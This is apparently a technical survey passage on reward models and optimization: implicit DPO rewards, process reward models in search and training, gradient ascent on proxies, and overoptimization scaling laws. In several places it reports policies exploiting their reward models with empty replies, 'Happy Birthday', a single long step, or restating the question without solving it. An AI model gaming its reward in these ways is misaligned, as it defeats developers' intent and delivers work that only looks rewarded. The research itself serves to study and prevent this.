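A developer can also use a DPO-trained model as a reward model by reading off its implicit rewards. These rewards often rank new responses less accurately than those of an explicit reward model, which computes a score from the language model's final internal state. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained both kinds of reward model from the same six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on the same pairs and with the same loss. The table shows their average ranking accuracy.

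| Training data and test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Chat: new pairs of the same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat: paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat: mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics: new pairs of the same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics: problems with differently worded answers | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics: chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

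Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can learn to recognize good answers without learning to write them, contrary to a popular explanation that it has the harder job because it must learn both. The implicit reward depends on the ratio of new to old probability, so a correct answer can get a high reward and still be extremely unlikely. If $\beta$ is 0.1, raising a correct answer's probability from one in a million to 2.7 in a million is enough for a reward gap of 0.1. In an experiment, a model learned to recognize routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. It ranked 99.3% of the test pairs correctly but failed to write a single correct route.

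Their explanation is that implicit rewards depend too much on the exact words. Suppose each response is one word and training changes only the output layer, which has separate weights for each word. The DPO loss for "yes" over "no" then changes only the weights for those two words. "Sure" and "never" still have equal implicit rewards, which give no basis for choosing between them. An explicit reward model instead learns one direction in the space of internal states, so if "sure" has a state similar to that of "yes", its score rises too.

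Real responses are longer, and training normally changes all the weights, but the weakness remained in experiments. Razin and colleagues trained models on a few fixed phrases of agreement and disagreement. When the phrases were reworded, the explicit reward models still ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit ones ranked about 2% correctly. That is far worse than guessing, so training had pushed the rewards of the paraphrases in the wrong direction.

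Later evidence is consistent with the general gap but doesn't test the explanation. In *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of diverse preferences, the implicit reward of an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model averaged 55.4%, while four explicit reward models of similar size averaged between 61.9% and 70.0%, but the models also differed in their training data. Razin and colleagues left open why implicit rewards did better when the test moved from chat to mathematics and code. For iterative DPO, the weakness with rewording is probably the more important of the two, since the samples a model labels for its own next round will mostly be new wordings of familiar answers.

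## Search needs scores for unfinished answers, and gradient search needs smoothness

A search procedure has to choose which unfinished answers to continue, so it relies on predictions about text the model hasn't written yet. If a prediction is wrong, the search can discard the only branch that leads to the right answer, and later scores can't recover it.

### A small search tree

Suppose a coat costs $60 after a 20% discount, and a policy must find the original price, which is $75. The table lists four first steps the policy might write. The value of a partial answer is the probability that the policy gets the right final answer from there, and a step's progress is the change in value it brings. Before any step, the value is 0.20.

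| First step | Probability | Correct? | Value | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restate the question | 0.25 | Yes | 0.20 | 0 |
| "20% of 60 is 12" | 0.50 | Yes | 0.03 | −0.17 |
| "0.8p = 60, where p is the old price" | 0.15 | Yes | 0.90 | +0.70 |
| "The discount was $20" | 0.10 | No | 0 | −0.20 |

Three of the four steps are correct, so a process reward model that measures only correctness would give those three about the same score. But after "20% of 60 is 12", the policy usually adds 12 to 60 and answers $72.

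With exact values, a beam search that keeps two branches first keeps the equation (0.90) and the restatement (0.20). The policy then proposes two continuations of each. The equation leads to "p = 75" (value 1) or, by a slip, "p = 48" (value 0). The restatement leads to the equation (0.90) or to "20% of 60 is 12" (0.03). The search keeps "p = 75" and the equation reached from the restatement, and it ends with the right answer.

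Suppose the scorer mistakenly gives the equation 0.15. It gives "20% of 60 is 12" 0.40, the restatement 0.20 and the $20 discount 0.05, so the equation drops out in the first round. In the second round the restatement leads to the equation again, but the scorer repeats its mistake, and two continuations of "20% of 60 is 12" with scores above 0.40 take both places. Both end in $72. Even a perfect judge of finished answers couldn't help, because the pool contains no right answer. Eight independent samples would include a right answer with probability $1 - 0.8^8$, or 83%. A finished answer is also easier to judge here, since anyone can check that 20% off $75 is $60.

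Tree search can recover from such a mistake if it keeps the branches it passes over. Monte Carlo tree search repeatedly picks a branch, extends it and updates its average score. It adds a bonus for branches it has rarely visited, so it eventually tries the equation, reaches "p = 75" and raises that branch's average. This takes more computation and works only if the later scores are more accurate than the first one.

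Longer answers give a search more chances to go wrong. If each pruning step has a 95% chance of keeping a correct branch, the branch survives 20 steps only 36% of the time. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) studies how guided generation amplifies a scorer's errors in this way, and shows that sampling with backtracking reduces the amplification.

### Value and progress

The value of an unfinished answer is the natural score for search because it predicts the final outcome. A developer can estimate it as the share of sampled continuations that succeed. The resulting label is noisy. One success in two continuations gives the same estimate as 50 in 100, but is much weaker evidence. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) therefore trains a model that predicts both a score and how reliable that score is. The search uses both to decide when to stop and which uncertain branch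 to continue. PPO trains a value model, but GRPO and RLOO do not. *Putting the Value Back in RL* points out that these two methods therefore leave no value model to reuse when the trained model is run.

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that value alone is a poor guide when the beam is small. Suppose one branch falls from 0.60 to 0.55 with its latest step, while another rises from 0.30 to 0.50. A search that keeps the highest value continues the first branch, although its latest step did harm. If the policy simply had to finish the answer from there, 0.55 would be the better choice. But the search has more rounds to go, and keeping only branches that started out well leaves it with few different approaches. Setlur and colleagues therefore rank steps by

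$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \alpha\, A^{\mu}(s,a),$$

where $Q^{\pi}$ is the value after taking step $a$ from partial answer $s$, $A^{\mu}$ is the progress that the step makes, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of progress. If both branches' progress is as above, the second branch wins for any $\alpha$ greater than 0.2.

Here $\mu$ is a prover, a second policy whose success rate is used to measure progress. A policy that almost never solves a problem has a value near zero before and after every step, so the change in its own value is a poor measure of a step's quality. One simple prover is the same policy with $K$ attempts, which succeeds with probability $1-(1-Q^{\pi})^K$ if a perfect checker picks among them. If two steps lead to success rates of 2% and 6%, four attempts widen the gap from 4 percentage points to 14. A prover that is too strong is also useless, because it almost always succeeds whichever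 step was taken. With 32 attempts, success rates of 30% and 50% both rise to practically 100%.

So a good prover must give different scores to the different steps that the policy writes. Setlur and colleagues prove that the guaranteed improvement from a training update grows with the variance of the prover's progress scores over those steps, and shrinks if the prover's ranking conflicts too much with the policy's own. This resembles the earlier result on reward variance, but applies to steps instead of whole responses.

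In experiments with Gemma models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on mathematics problems, beam search that scored unfinished answers by value and progress was more than 8% more accurate than reranking finished answers with an outcome reward model, and it used between a fifth and two thirds of the computation. A prover given four attempts worked better than one given two or 32. For the 27-billion-parameter policy, the 9-billion-parameter model was a better prover than the policy itself.

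### Branches of different length

When a process reward model scores each step separately, the developer has to combine the scores. Suppose a correct solution has ten steps, each scored 0.95, and a wrong one has three steps, scored 0.95, 0.95 and 0.70.

| Rule | Correct, ten steps | Wrong, three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Geometric mean | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Minimum | 0.95 | 0.70 |
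| Last step | 0.95 | 0.70 |

The wrong solution gets the higher product because each extra step lowers the product slightly. A true value estimate avoids this problem because the latest score already accounts for everything written so far.

In *StrictPRMBench*, Zheng (2026) compared two rules for combining step scores, the product and the geometric mean, using the same scores and candidates. For each problem, Zheng took a pool of 32 solutions, deleted one step from one solution, and replaced a different candidate with the shortened version. This replacement changed which solution was selected more often under the product than under the geometric mean in all 14 combinations of seven scorers and two mathematics benchmarks, by 9.6 percentage points on average. With a current Qwen process reward model, the difference was only one or two points and not clearly distinguishable from chance.

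A different selection can be just as accurate. On the original pools, selecting by the Qwen scores gave 447 correct answers out of 500 on GSM8K under both the product and the geometric mean. On MATH-500, the product gave 372 and the geometric mean 369. The two rules chose different solutions on 216 of the MATH-500 problems, but usually both solutions were right or both were wrong. These tests reranked finished solutions. In a search, the rule also decides which branches to keep, so an error may do more harm.

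### When search loses to repeated sampling

A larger beam uses more computation, which should help search, but it also gives the scorer more chances to rank a bad branch above a good one. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compares beam search with independent sampling, using two 7-billion-parameter models. It counts a problem as solved if at least one of the complete answers is right. The table shows search's lead over sampling, in percentage points, for one of the models, DeepSeekMath, on the MATH benchmark. For the last column, the training data contained no problems of the hardest level.

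| Scorer and number of complete answers | Easiest level | Middle level | Hardest level | Hardest level, unseen in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value model, 1 answer | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 | +1.2 |
| Value model, 32 answers | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 | −32.8 |
| Process reward model, 1 answer | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| Process reward model, 32 answers | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 | −39.1 |

Search did better with a single answer but worse with 32, and its losses were larger on harder problems, where developers most want it to help. The comparison even favored search, which generated eight candidate steps for each one it kept. Yu and colleagues found that in 77–89% of the value-guided search's failures, the policy had produced a promising partial answer and the scorer had discarded it. The table doesn't show whether value or correctness is the better signal, because the process reward model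 learned from noisy labels that came from continuations.

Having one right answer among 32 is useful only if something can pick it out. A user who needs a single answer might still do better with search. The beam search by Setlur and colleagues beat reranking with up to 128 answers, and it found at least one right answer more often than independent sampling did. The loss that Yu and colleagues observed therefore seems to depend on the scorer and isn't inevitable with a large budget.

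*Why Deterministic PRM Guidance Underperforms in Discrete Diffusion Reasoning* (Zhan, Liu and Gao, 2026) separates the harm done by pruning from the harm done by a poor final choice. The experiments used Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which starts with every word of the answer hidden and reveals words in any order. A process reward model scored eight partly revealed answers at a time, and the search kept only the best one. This search reached 65.2% on GSM8K, while sampling eight answers independently and reranking them with an outcome reward model reached 75.1% with almost the same computation. With 32 candidates, the gap grew from 10 to 13 points.

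Pruning discarded right answers. At least one of eight independent samples was right on 81.1% of problems, but the pool left by the guided search contained a right answer on only 67.3%. In 46% of cases, keeping a single candidate at the earliest pruning point removed every branch that would have succeeded, compared with 20% at the last point. The scorer was weakest early on, when nearly all words were hidden. The area under its ROC curve was then 0.54, where 0.5 is guessing, and it rose to 0.77 when few words were hidden.

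Better training can only partly fix this. Zhan and colleagues prove that no scorer's area can exceed

$$\frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{I}{2\,\pi_0\,\pi_1}},$$

where $I$ is the information that the partial answer contains about whether the final answer will be correct, and $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ are the shares of wrong and correct outcomes. If half the outcomes are correct and $I$ is 0.01 nats (a unit of information), the limit is 0.64.

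They then tried a gentler method that resamples candidates according to their scores instead of keeping only the best. This raised the share of pools with a right answer back to 77.9%, but the accuracy of the final choice stayed at 65.5% because the process reward model was also poor at scoring finished answers. After retraining on finished answers alone, the same kind of model reranked independent samples as well as the outcome reward model did. Programming problems isolate the harm from pruning more clearly, with one process reward model reaching 65.5% when it reranked finished programs and 50.9% when it guided the search.

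Search can also require a scorer to judge partial answers unlike those in its training data. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) used a 72-billion-parameter process reward model for mathematics to guide an AI system that analyzes data. As the beam search budget grew, accuracy fell from 33.6% to 30.9%, then partly recovered to 32.4%. With a reward model trained for data analysis, it rose from 35.3% to 38.9%. Best-of-n with the mathematics model also got worse, falling from 31.3% to 29.1% as the number of samples rose from 8 to 16, so beam search isn't the only cause. *PRO-Step* (2026) reports a similar decline when general and mathematical process reward models reranked answers that had to draw on retrieved documents. The models often gave high scores to coherent reasoning based on invented facts.

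The simplest remedies rely less on the scorer. Yu and colleagues chose branches at random, favoring those with higher scores, and kept a promising branch up to 12 percentage points more often. Zhan and colleagues raised accuracy by 4.5 points by keeping two candidates instead of one, and pruning less often and later also helped. Neither change was enough to match the accuracy of reranking.

### Process rewards in training

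*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model, lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. They reranked answers well and could assist guided search, but in large-scale reinforcement learning their benefits were small compared with the extra computation. The report gives three reasons: steps in general reasoning are hard to define, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, and the policy inevitably learns to exploit the reward model. The developers also tried to produce training data with Monte Carlo tree search, but could not get the value model to keep improving. The report cautions that these failures don't prove the methods can't work.

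Part of the trouble is how training adds up the rewards. Reinforcement learning normally credits each step with its own reward plus all later ones. Suppose a response has two planning steps with rewards of +0.8 each, then a wrong calculation with −0.6 and a conclusion with −0.2. The first planning step gets a total of +0.8, even though the answer is wrong. At +0.8 per step, a response with ten planning steps and no solution would get 8.0, while a correct solution with four good steps would get only 3.2.

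*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the sum with the minimum. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's reward, and later steps get zero. In the example, the planning steps and the wrong calculation all get −0.6. Ten planning steps score no higher than a correct solution whose steps score 0.8, because extra steps can never raise the minimum.

They first tested their process reward model by having it choose among 1,024 answers to each MATH problem. It reached 62.6% accuracy, compared with 57.4% for majority voting. They then used the same model to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With summed rewards, training collapsed after 25 steps, and by step 80 the average score on five mathematics benchmarks was about 30, below the untrained model's 39.5. With the minimum reward instead of the sum, the average reached 49.3, slightly above the 48.3 from training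 on answer checks. It also took about 30% as many steps as training on answer checks to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500.

The policy still learned to exploit the process reward model, but later, at around step 270. It got high rewards for irrelevant replies such as "Happy Birthday" and for empty ones. Cheng and colleagues explain that the reward model processes text from left to right, so it can't detect that no solution will follow. The minimum may also have contributed, since it gives the policy no reason to write more steps. Adding answer checks on a tenth of the problems reduced the exploitation and raised the average to 53.3. That was 5 points higher than training on answer checks alone, but 4.5 of those points came from one small benchmark, AMC23, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

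*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) found similar behavior when process rewards were the only signal. Some policies learned to write empty or nonsensical responses. Another put its entire solution into a single long step, which left no intermediate steps to score.

Rewarding progress avoids the problem with sums in a different way. If $V_h$ is the value after step $h$ of a response with $H$ steps, the changes add up to

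$$(V_1 - V_0) + (V_2 - V_1) + \dots + (V_H - V_{H-1}) = V_H - V_0.$$

Restating the coat question ten times adds nothing to this total. But if we also credited each step with all later progress, its credit would be the final outcome minus the value before the step. The step can't affect that earlier value, so the expected update would be the same as with the outcome reward alone. Setlur and colleagues instead credit each step with the final outcome plus its own progress under the prover. The prover must differ from the policy, because the policy's own progress would only repeat information already in the outcome reward.

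Policies trained with this reward were more than 7% more accurate than those trained with an outcome reward model and needed about a sixth of the training samples. A value score from a strong prover worked badly as a training reward. A strong prover can still succeed after a useless step, so that step gets a high score, and the policies learned to rephrase the question without solving it. High scores for useless steps do less damage in search, where such a step only wastes a round.

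*rePIRL* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on problems the model initially failed to solve, where an answer check gives almost no signal. A learned process reward produced early gains and higher final accuracy than the answer check. Process rewards can therefore help training, especially when correct answers are rare, but the longer runs without an outcome check ended with models exploiting the process reward.

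### Climbing the reward's own gradient

All the optimizers so far use only the scores of outputs. If an output consists of continuous numbers, such as the pixels of an image or the measurements of a mechanical part, and the reward model is a neural network, an optimizer can also calculate how a small change in each number would change the score. In design by gradient ascent, it repeatedly moves the output in the direction that raises the score fastest. Developers can train an image generator in the same way. If $g_\theta$ turns random noise $z$ into an image $y = g_\theta(z)$, the chain rule gives

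$$\nabla_\theta\, r\big(g_\theta(z)\big) = \left(\frac{\partial g_\theta(z)}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_y\, r(y).$$

The last factor is the reward model's slope, or gradient, which neither policy-gradient training nor best-of-n uses. Optimizing text by following this gradient is harder because words are discrete. Zhan and colleagues note that guidance for continuous diffusion models can rely on gradients, whereas guidance for hidden words needs a scorer that gives informative scores to partial text.

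A proxy can have nearly correct values and useless slopes. Let the output be a single number $x$ between 0 and 2, with true reward $r^*(x) = 1-(x-1)^2$, and let the proxy add a small ripple:

$$r(x) = 1-(x-1)^2 + 0.01\sin(1000x).$$

The proxy's values are never off by more than 0.01. It ranks at least 93% of random pairs correctly, and best-of-n with this proxy loses at most 0.02 of true reward compared with a perfect ranker. But the ripple's slope reaches 10, while the true slope at $x = 0$ is 2. Gradient ascent with small steps from $x = 0$ therefore stops on the first ripple, at about $x = 0.002$, where the true reward is 0.004, compared with a maximum of 1.

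With many inputs, wrong slopes can also make a reward easy to exploit. Suppose an image has a million pixel values, and the reward model's score has a slope of 0.001 for each. Changing every value by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score adds $1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.001 \times 0.01 = 10$ to the score. Random changes of the same size would typically move it by only 0.01, because they mostly cancel. An optimizer that samples images would hardly ever find such a change, but the gradient shows which way to change every value. Image classifiers have this weakness, so changes too small for a person to notice can make them confidently wrong.

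**Smoothness constraints** limit how quickly the slope can change. Let the proxy's error be at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere on the line, and let the second derivative of that error be at most $M$. A classical inequality then limits the error in the slope to

$$\sqrt{2\varepsilon M}.$$

For the rippled proxy, $M$ is 10,000 and the limit on the slope error is 14, which is too large to give a useful guarantee. If a constraint brought $M$ down to 4 with the same $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, the slope would be off by at most 0.28. Gradient ascent could then stop only where the true slope is at most 0.28, and the true reward there is at least 0.98.

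Developers can penalize steep slopes during training or average the score over slightly altered copies of the output. If the copies are made by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.005, averaging shrinks the ripple by a factor of about 270,000 and leaves the true slope unchanged. Estimating the average takes many evaluations, and averaging would also blur any real detail as fine as the ripple.

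A smooth proxy can still be wrong. Suppose a developer has data only for $x$ between 0 and 1 and fits the straight line $x + 1/6$. The line is smooth and ranks every pair in the data correctly, but gradient ascent follows it past the best output. At $x = 3$, the proxy reward is 3.17 but the true reward is −3.

**Adversarial training** looks for such outputs. The developer runs gradient ascent against the proxy, obtains true scores for the outputs it finds, adds them to the training data and fits the proxy again. In the example, a label at $x = 3$ would show that the reward has to come down somewhere after 1, provided the new proxy can curve. For image classifiers, this kind of training greatly reduces the effect of small malicious changes, though it usually reduces accuracy on ordinary images. It also tends to change the slopes so that following them produces features a person can recognize.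 It protects mainly against the kinds of change that the developer searched for. New labels can be expensive when someone must build and test each design. The developer could instead give low scores to the outputs that ascent finds, without testing them, but this would also penalize unusual but good designs.

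## Errors far from the data, and how far each optimizer goes to find them

A reward model learns from a sample of mostly ordinary responses, but an optimizer selects unusually high-scoring ones. With 1,000 draws, best-of-n returns a response that outscores, on average, 99.9% of what the starting policy writes. The training data will have contained few such responses, so the reward model has to extrapolate. Policy-gradient training moves away from the data gradually. Each update makes high-scoring responses more common, the next batch contains some that score a little higher, and after enough updates the policy mostly writes text that it hardly ever wrote before training.

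*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the 2022 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, gives answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may learn that longer is better without limit, and an optimizer will eventually push answers past the length where this stops being true. Optimization also favors the proxy's mistakes directly, because when two responses are equally good and the proxy overrates one, the optimizer chooses that one.

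### The KL divergence of best-of-n

For best-of-n, there is a simple formula for the distance from the starting policy. Describe each response by its quantile $u$, the share of the policy's responses that score lower. A single draw has a quantile spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the best of $n$ draws has density $nu^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is therefore

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

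The distance is 0.64 for $n = 4$ draws, 3.17 for $n = 64$ and 5.91 for $n = 1{,}000$. It grows so slowly that reaching 20 would take about 1.3 billion draws.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound, although many papers treat it as exact. If a policy has two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. In the earlier example with four responses, the true values are 0.59 for $n = 4$ and 2.29 for $n = 64$. The formula is nearly exact when every response has a probability far below $1/n^2$, so that the same response rarely turns up twice. Long answers usually meet this condition, but one-word answers may not.

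### True reward under two optimizers

Gao, Schulman and Hilton were the first to measure carefully how true reward changes with this distance. Their gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and labeled 100,000 pairs of the policy's responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as the winner. They held back a tenth of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n and PPO separately, and scored the results with the gold model.

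With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method and proxy. The researchers chose the first formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The second can't hold very close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

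Both curves rise and then fall. Under the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at $d = a/2b$ and falls to zero at $d = a/b$, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. Under the reinforcement learning formula, it peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and falls to zero at $d = e^{a/b}$, about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Reinforcement learning needed more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to make it worse, but it isn't safer, because it also accumulates KL divergence much faster. Without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

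A policy can also change in ways that increase the KL divergence without affecting the proxy or true reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization across methods. When they plotted the true reward against the proxy reward instead, reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike. This favors a general measure of reward models, since one curve per proxy would roughly describe the results of either optimizer. Reinforcement learning still needed a larger rise in the proxy at first to reach the same true reward, but it later peaked at a higher true reward than best-of-n.

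Other results suggest that much of the outcome depends on the proxy. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so the true reward declined less. The true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for the smaller one. Weak evidence also suggested that two proxies with the same validation loss are equally robust to optimization, whatever their size and amount of training data. A KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but not the true reward, so it worked like stopping early. The researchers caution that this last result could depend on the training settings.

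Random noise in the proxy cannot explain the decline. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Each extra point of proxy reward then brings half a point of true reward on average, so the expected true reward still rises. Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute the decline mainly to the proxy failing outside its training data. Training a new reward model on fresh responses during the run should help. If the developer divides the distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages with a new proxy for each, their formula predicts an additional gain of $b\,d \log k$, assuming $a$ and $b$ stay the same at every stage. They did not test this prediction.

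### Coverage and the loss that no method can avoid

Huang and colleagues ask how much true reward any method must lose if it can only draw responses from the starting policy and score them with the proxy. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy that the method tries to match. They measure coverage by

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right],$$

which is large when the starting policy rarely writes the responses that $\pi^*$ prefers. If $\pi^*$ always gives a response that the starting policy writes 1% of the time, $C$ is 100. With $\varepsilon^2$ for the proxy's mean squared error on the starting policy's responses, they prove that for every method there is a case in which it loses at least

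$$\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

The reason is again that a large error on a rare response adds little to the mean squared error. If $\varepsilon^2$ is 0.0004 and all of it comes from the response the starting policy writes 1% of the time, the proxy is wrong about that response by 0.2, because $0.01 \times 0.2^2 = 0.0004$. This error equals $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, and no number of further draws from the starting policy would reveal it.

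Best-of-n can do worse than this. Up to constant factors, its loss is at most

$$\frac{C \log(1/\varepsilon)}{n} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$$

for rewards between 0 and 1, once $n$ is large enough for the sample to contain good responses. The first term falls with $n$ because a larger sample is more likely to contain a response as good as those of $\pi^*$. The second rises because best-of-n can multiply the probability of any response by up to $n$, including the responses that the proxy overrates. In the worst cases, performance declines once $n$ passes a critical value. Even at the best $n$, the loss can be proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ instead of $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, that is 0.01 instead of 0.001, leaving out constants.

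Huang and colleagues propose a pessimistic sampler that avoids this decline. It aims to return each response with probability

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\max\left\{\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda}{\beta},\; 0\right\},$$

where the sampler sets $\lambda$ so that the probabilities add up to one. KL-penalized training multiplies a response's probability by an exponential of its score, whereas here the factor grows only in a straight line. For the earlier prompt with true rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, $\beta = 1$ gives $\lambda = 0$ and probabilities of 0, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3.

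Suppose all ordinary responses score 1, but one bad response, which the starting policy writes once in a million draws, wrongly scores 20. $R$ is the range of the scores.

| Method | Largest factor by which a probability can grow | Chance of the bad response |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-1,000 | $n$ | 0.1% |
| KL-penalized optimum, $\beta = 1$ | $e^{R/\beta}$ | 99.4% |
| Pessimistic sampler, $\beta = 1$ | about $R/\beta$ | 0.002% |

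The two values of $\beta$ belong to different penalties, so the table doesn't compare equally strong settings. With $\beta = 2$, the KL-penalized optimum would give the bad response only 1.3% of the time. But a developer who doesn't know about the error has no reason to choose $\beta = 2$ over $\beta = 1$.

With a fixed $\beta$, the sampler's loss stays below a limit no matter how many responses it draws, so $n$ can be as large as the budget allows. The best $\beta$ depends on $C$ and $\varepsilon$, which a developer usually doesn't know.

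### The turning point in practice

Huang and colleagues tested the sampler on GSM8K, among other tasks. With a weak reward model called OASST, best-of-n first raised accuracy and then lowered it as $n$ grew, while the pessimistic sampler kept improving. The table shows the change in accuracy on GSM8K, as a percentage of the starting policy's accuracy, for Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, with each of four reward models of increasing size. The margins of error are about one point.

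| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | Pessimistic sampler |
|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| Armo-RM | +13.1 | +12.4 |

The sampler prevented a real loss with the weakest reward model and made little difference with the two largest. The comparison favors the sampler somewhat, because the researchers chose the best $\beta$ for it but not the best $n$ for best-of-n. They suspect that the advantage was small because each answer was either right or wrong. Under their theory, best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ is close to the best possible for such tasks.

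A sampler can also be too cautious. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) ran similar tests with up to 1,024 draws and found that the pessimistic sampler often stopped improving early and missed gains that were available when the reward model was reliable. Their own method estimates how the top scores are spread on each prompt. If many responses score near the maximum, it weights them almost linearly, like the pessimistic sampler, and if high scores are rare, it weights them almost exponentially. It reached a higher peak than the pessimistic sampler without the late decline of best-of-n, but its estimate of the spread is noisy with fewer than 50 draws. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also reports that best-of-n improved and then declined on GSM8K, and proposes another cautious variant that kept improving with more draws.

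For tasks with right and wrong answers, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, give a formula for the turning point. Best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers are normally distributed with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers are more spread out, more draws help at first and later hurt. The best wrong answer catches up at about $n^\star$ draws, where

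$$\log n^\star = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c - \mu_w}{\sigma_w - \sigma_c}\right)^{2}.$$

The result is very sensitive to the spreads. If the means are 1 apart and $\sigma_c = 1$, then $n^\star$ is about 268,000 for $\sigma_w = 1.2$, 259 for $\sigma_w = 1.3$ and 7 for $\sigma_w = 1.5$. A test with few draws would hardly distinguish the reward model with $\sigma_w = 1.2$ from the one with $\sigma_w = 1.3$.

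Yano and colleagues checked real scores from six reward models, using 10,000 responses to each problem in a large set of mathematics and programming problems. Right answers had higher scores on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. They then estimated $n^\star$ from the scores alone, without knowing which answers were right, and stopped sampling there. This saved computation on all the problems, but improved accuracy only on those where best-of-n eventually declined.

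### How much optimization the data can support

More preference data should allow more optimization before the proxy fails, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of all possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The developer has $M$ comparisons and may move the policy by a KL divergence of at most $K$. If a fraction $p$ of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, the gain in true reward is at most

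$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

Both the divergence and the data limit how much expected reward a policy can gain. A policy that stays within a divergence of $K$ can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, even with perfect knowledge. This matches the early part of Gao's curves, where the gain rises in proportion to $d$. The data also limit the gain because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the developer has no information about the rest. On average, about $2pM$ of the compared responses are relevant to the prompt, and the best of that many normal draws is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$ above the mean.

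Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a proxy that come within a factor of about 1.4 of the limit when $K$ and $M$ are large. They conclude that $K$ should grow like $\log(pM)$. For best-of-n, KL divergence grows like $\log n$, so $n$ should grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. More data raises the data limit slowly. If $p = 1$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only 37%.

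They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter model as the true reward and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each amount of data, they found the highest true reward that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 draws. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$. A curve based on $\log M$ explained 99.0% and was slightly better when the labels were noisy. For the two larger proxies, the square root fitted significantly better.

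They repeated the test with policy tilting, which weights each sampled response by an exponential of its proxy score and so imitates the optimum of KL-penalized training. The results were nearly identical, with 99.1% for the smallest proxy. The same law in the amount of data held for both ways of using the scores, which is further evidence for a general measure. But tilting only reweighted a fixed pool of 8,192 responses to each prompt. No policy was trained, so the test doesn't show what happens when policy-gradient training moves beyond such a pool.

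The formula also predicts that the gain levels off rather than falls. In the construction that nearly reaches the limit, the proxy scores each response at its expected true reward given the comparisons, so a response we know nothing about gets an average score. Optimizing this proxy never lowers the true reward on average. Real reward models depart from this ideal, often by giving high scores to unfamiliar responses, and the decline has to come from departures of this kind.

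### When a KL penalty does not protect

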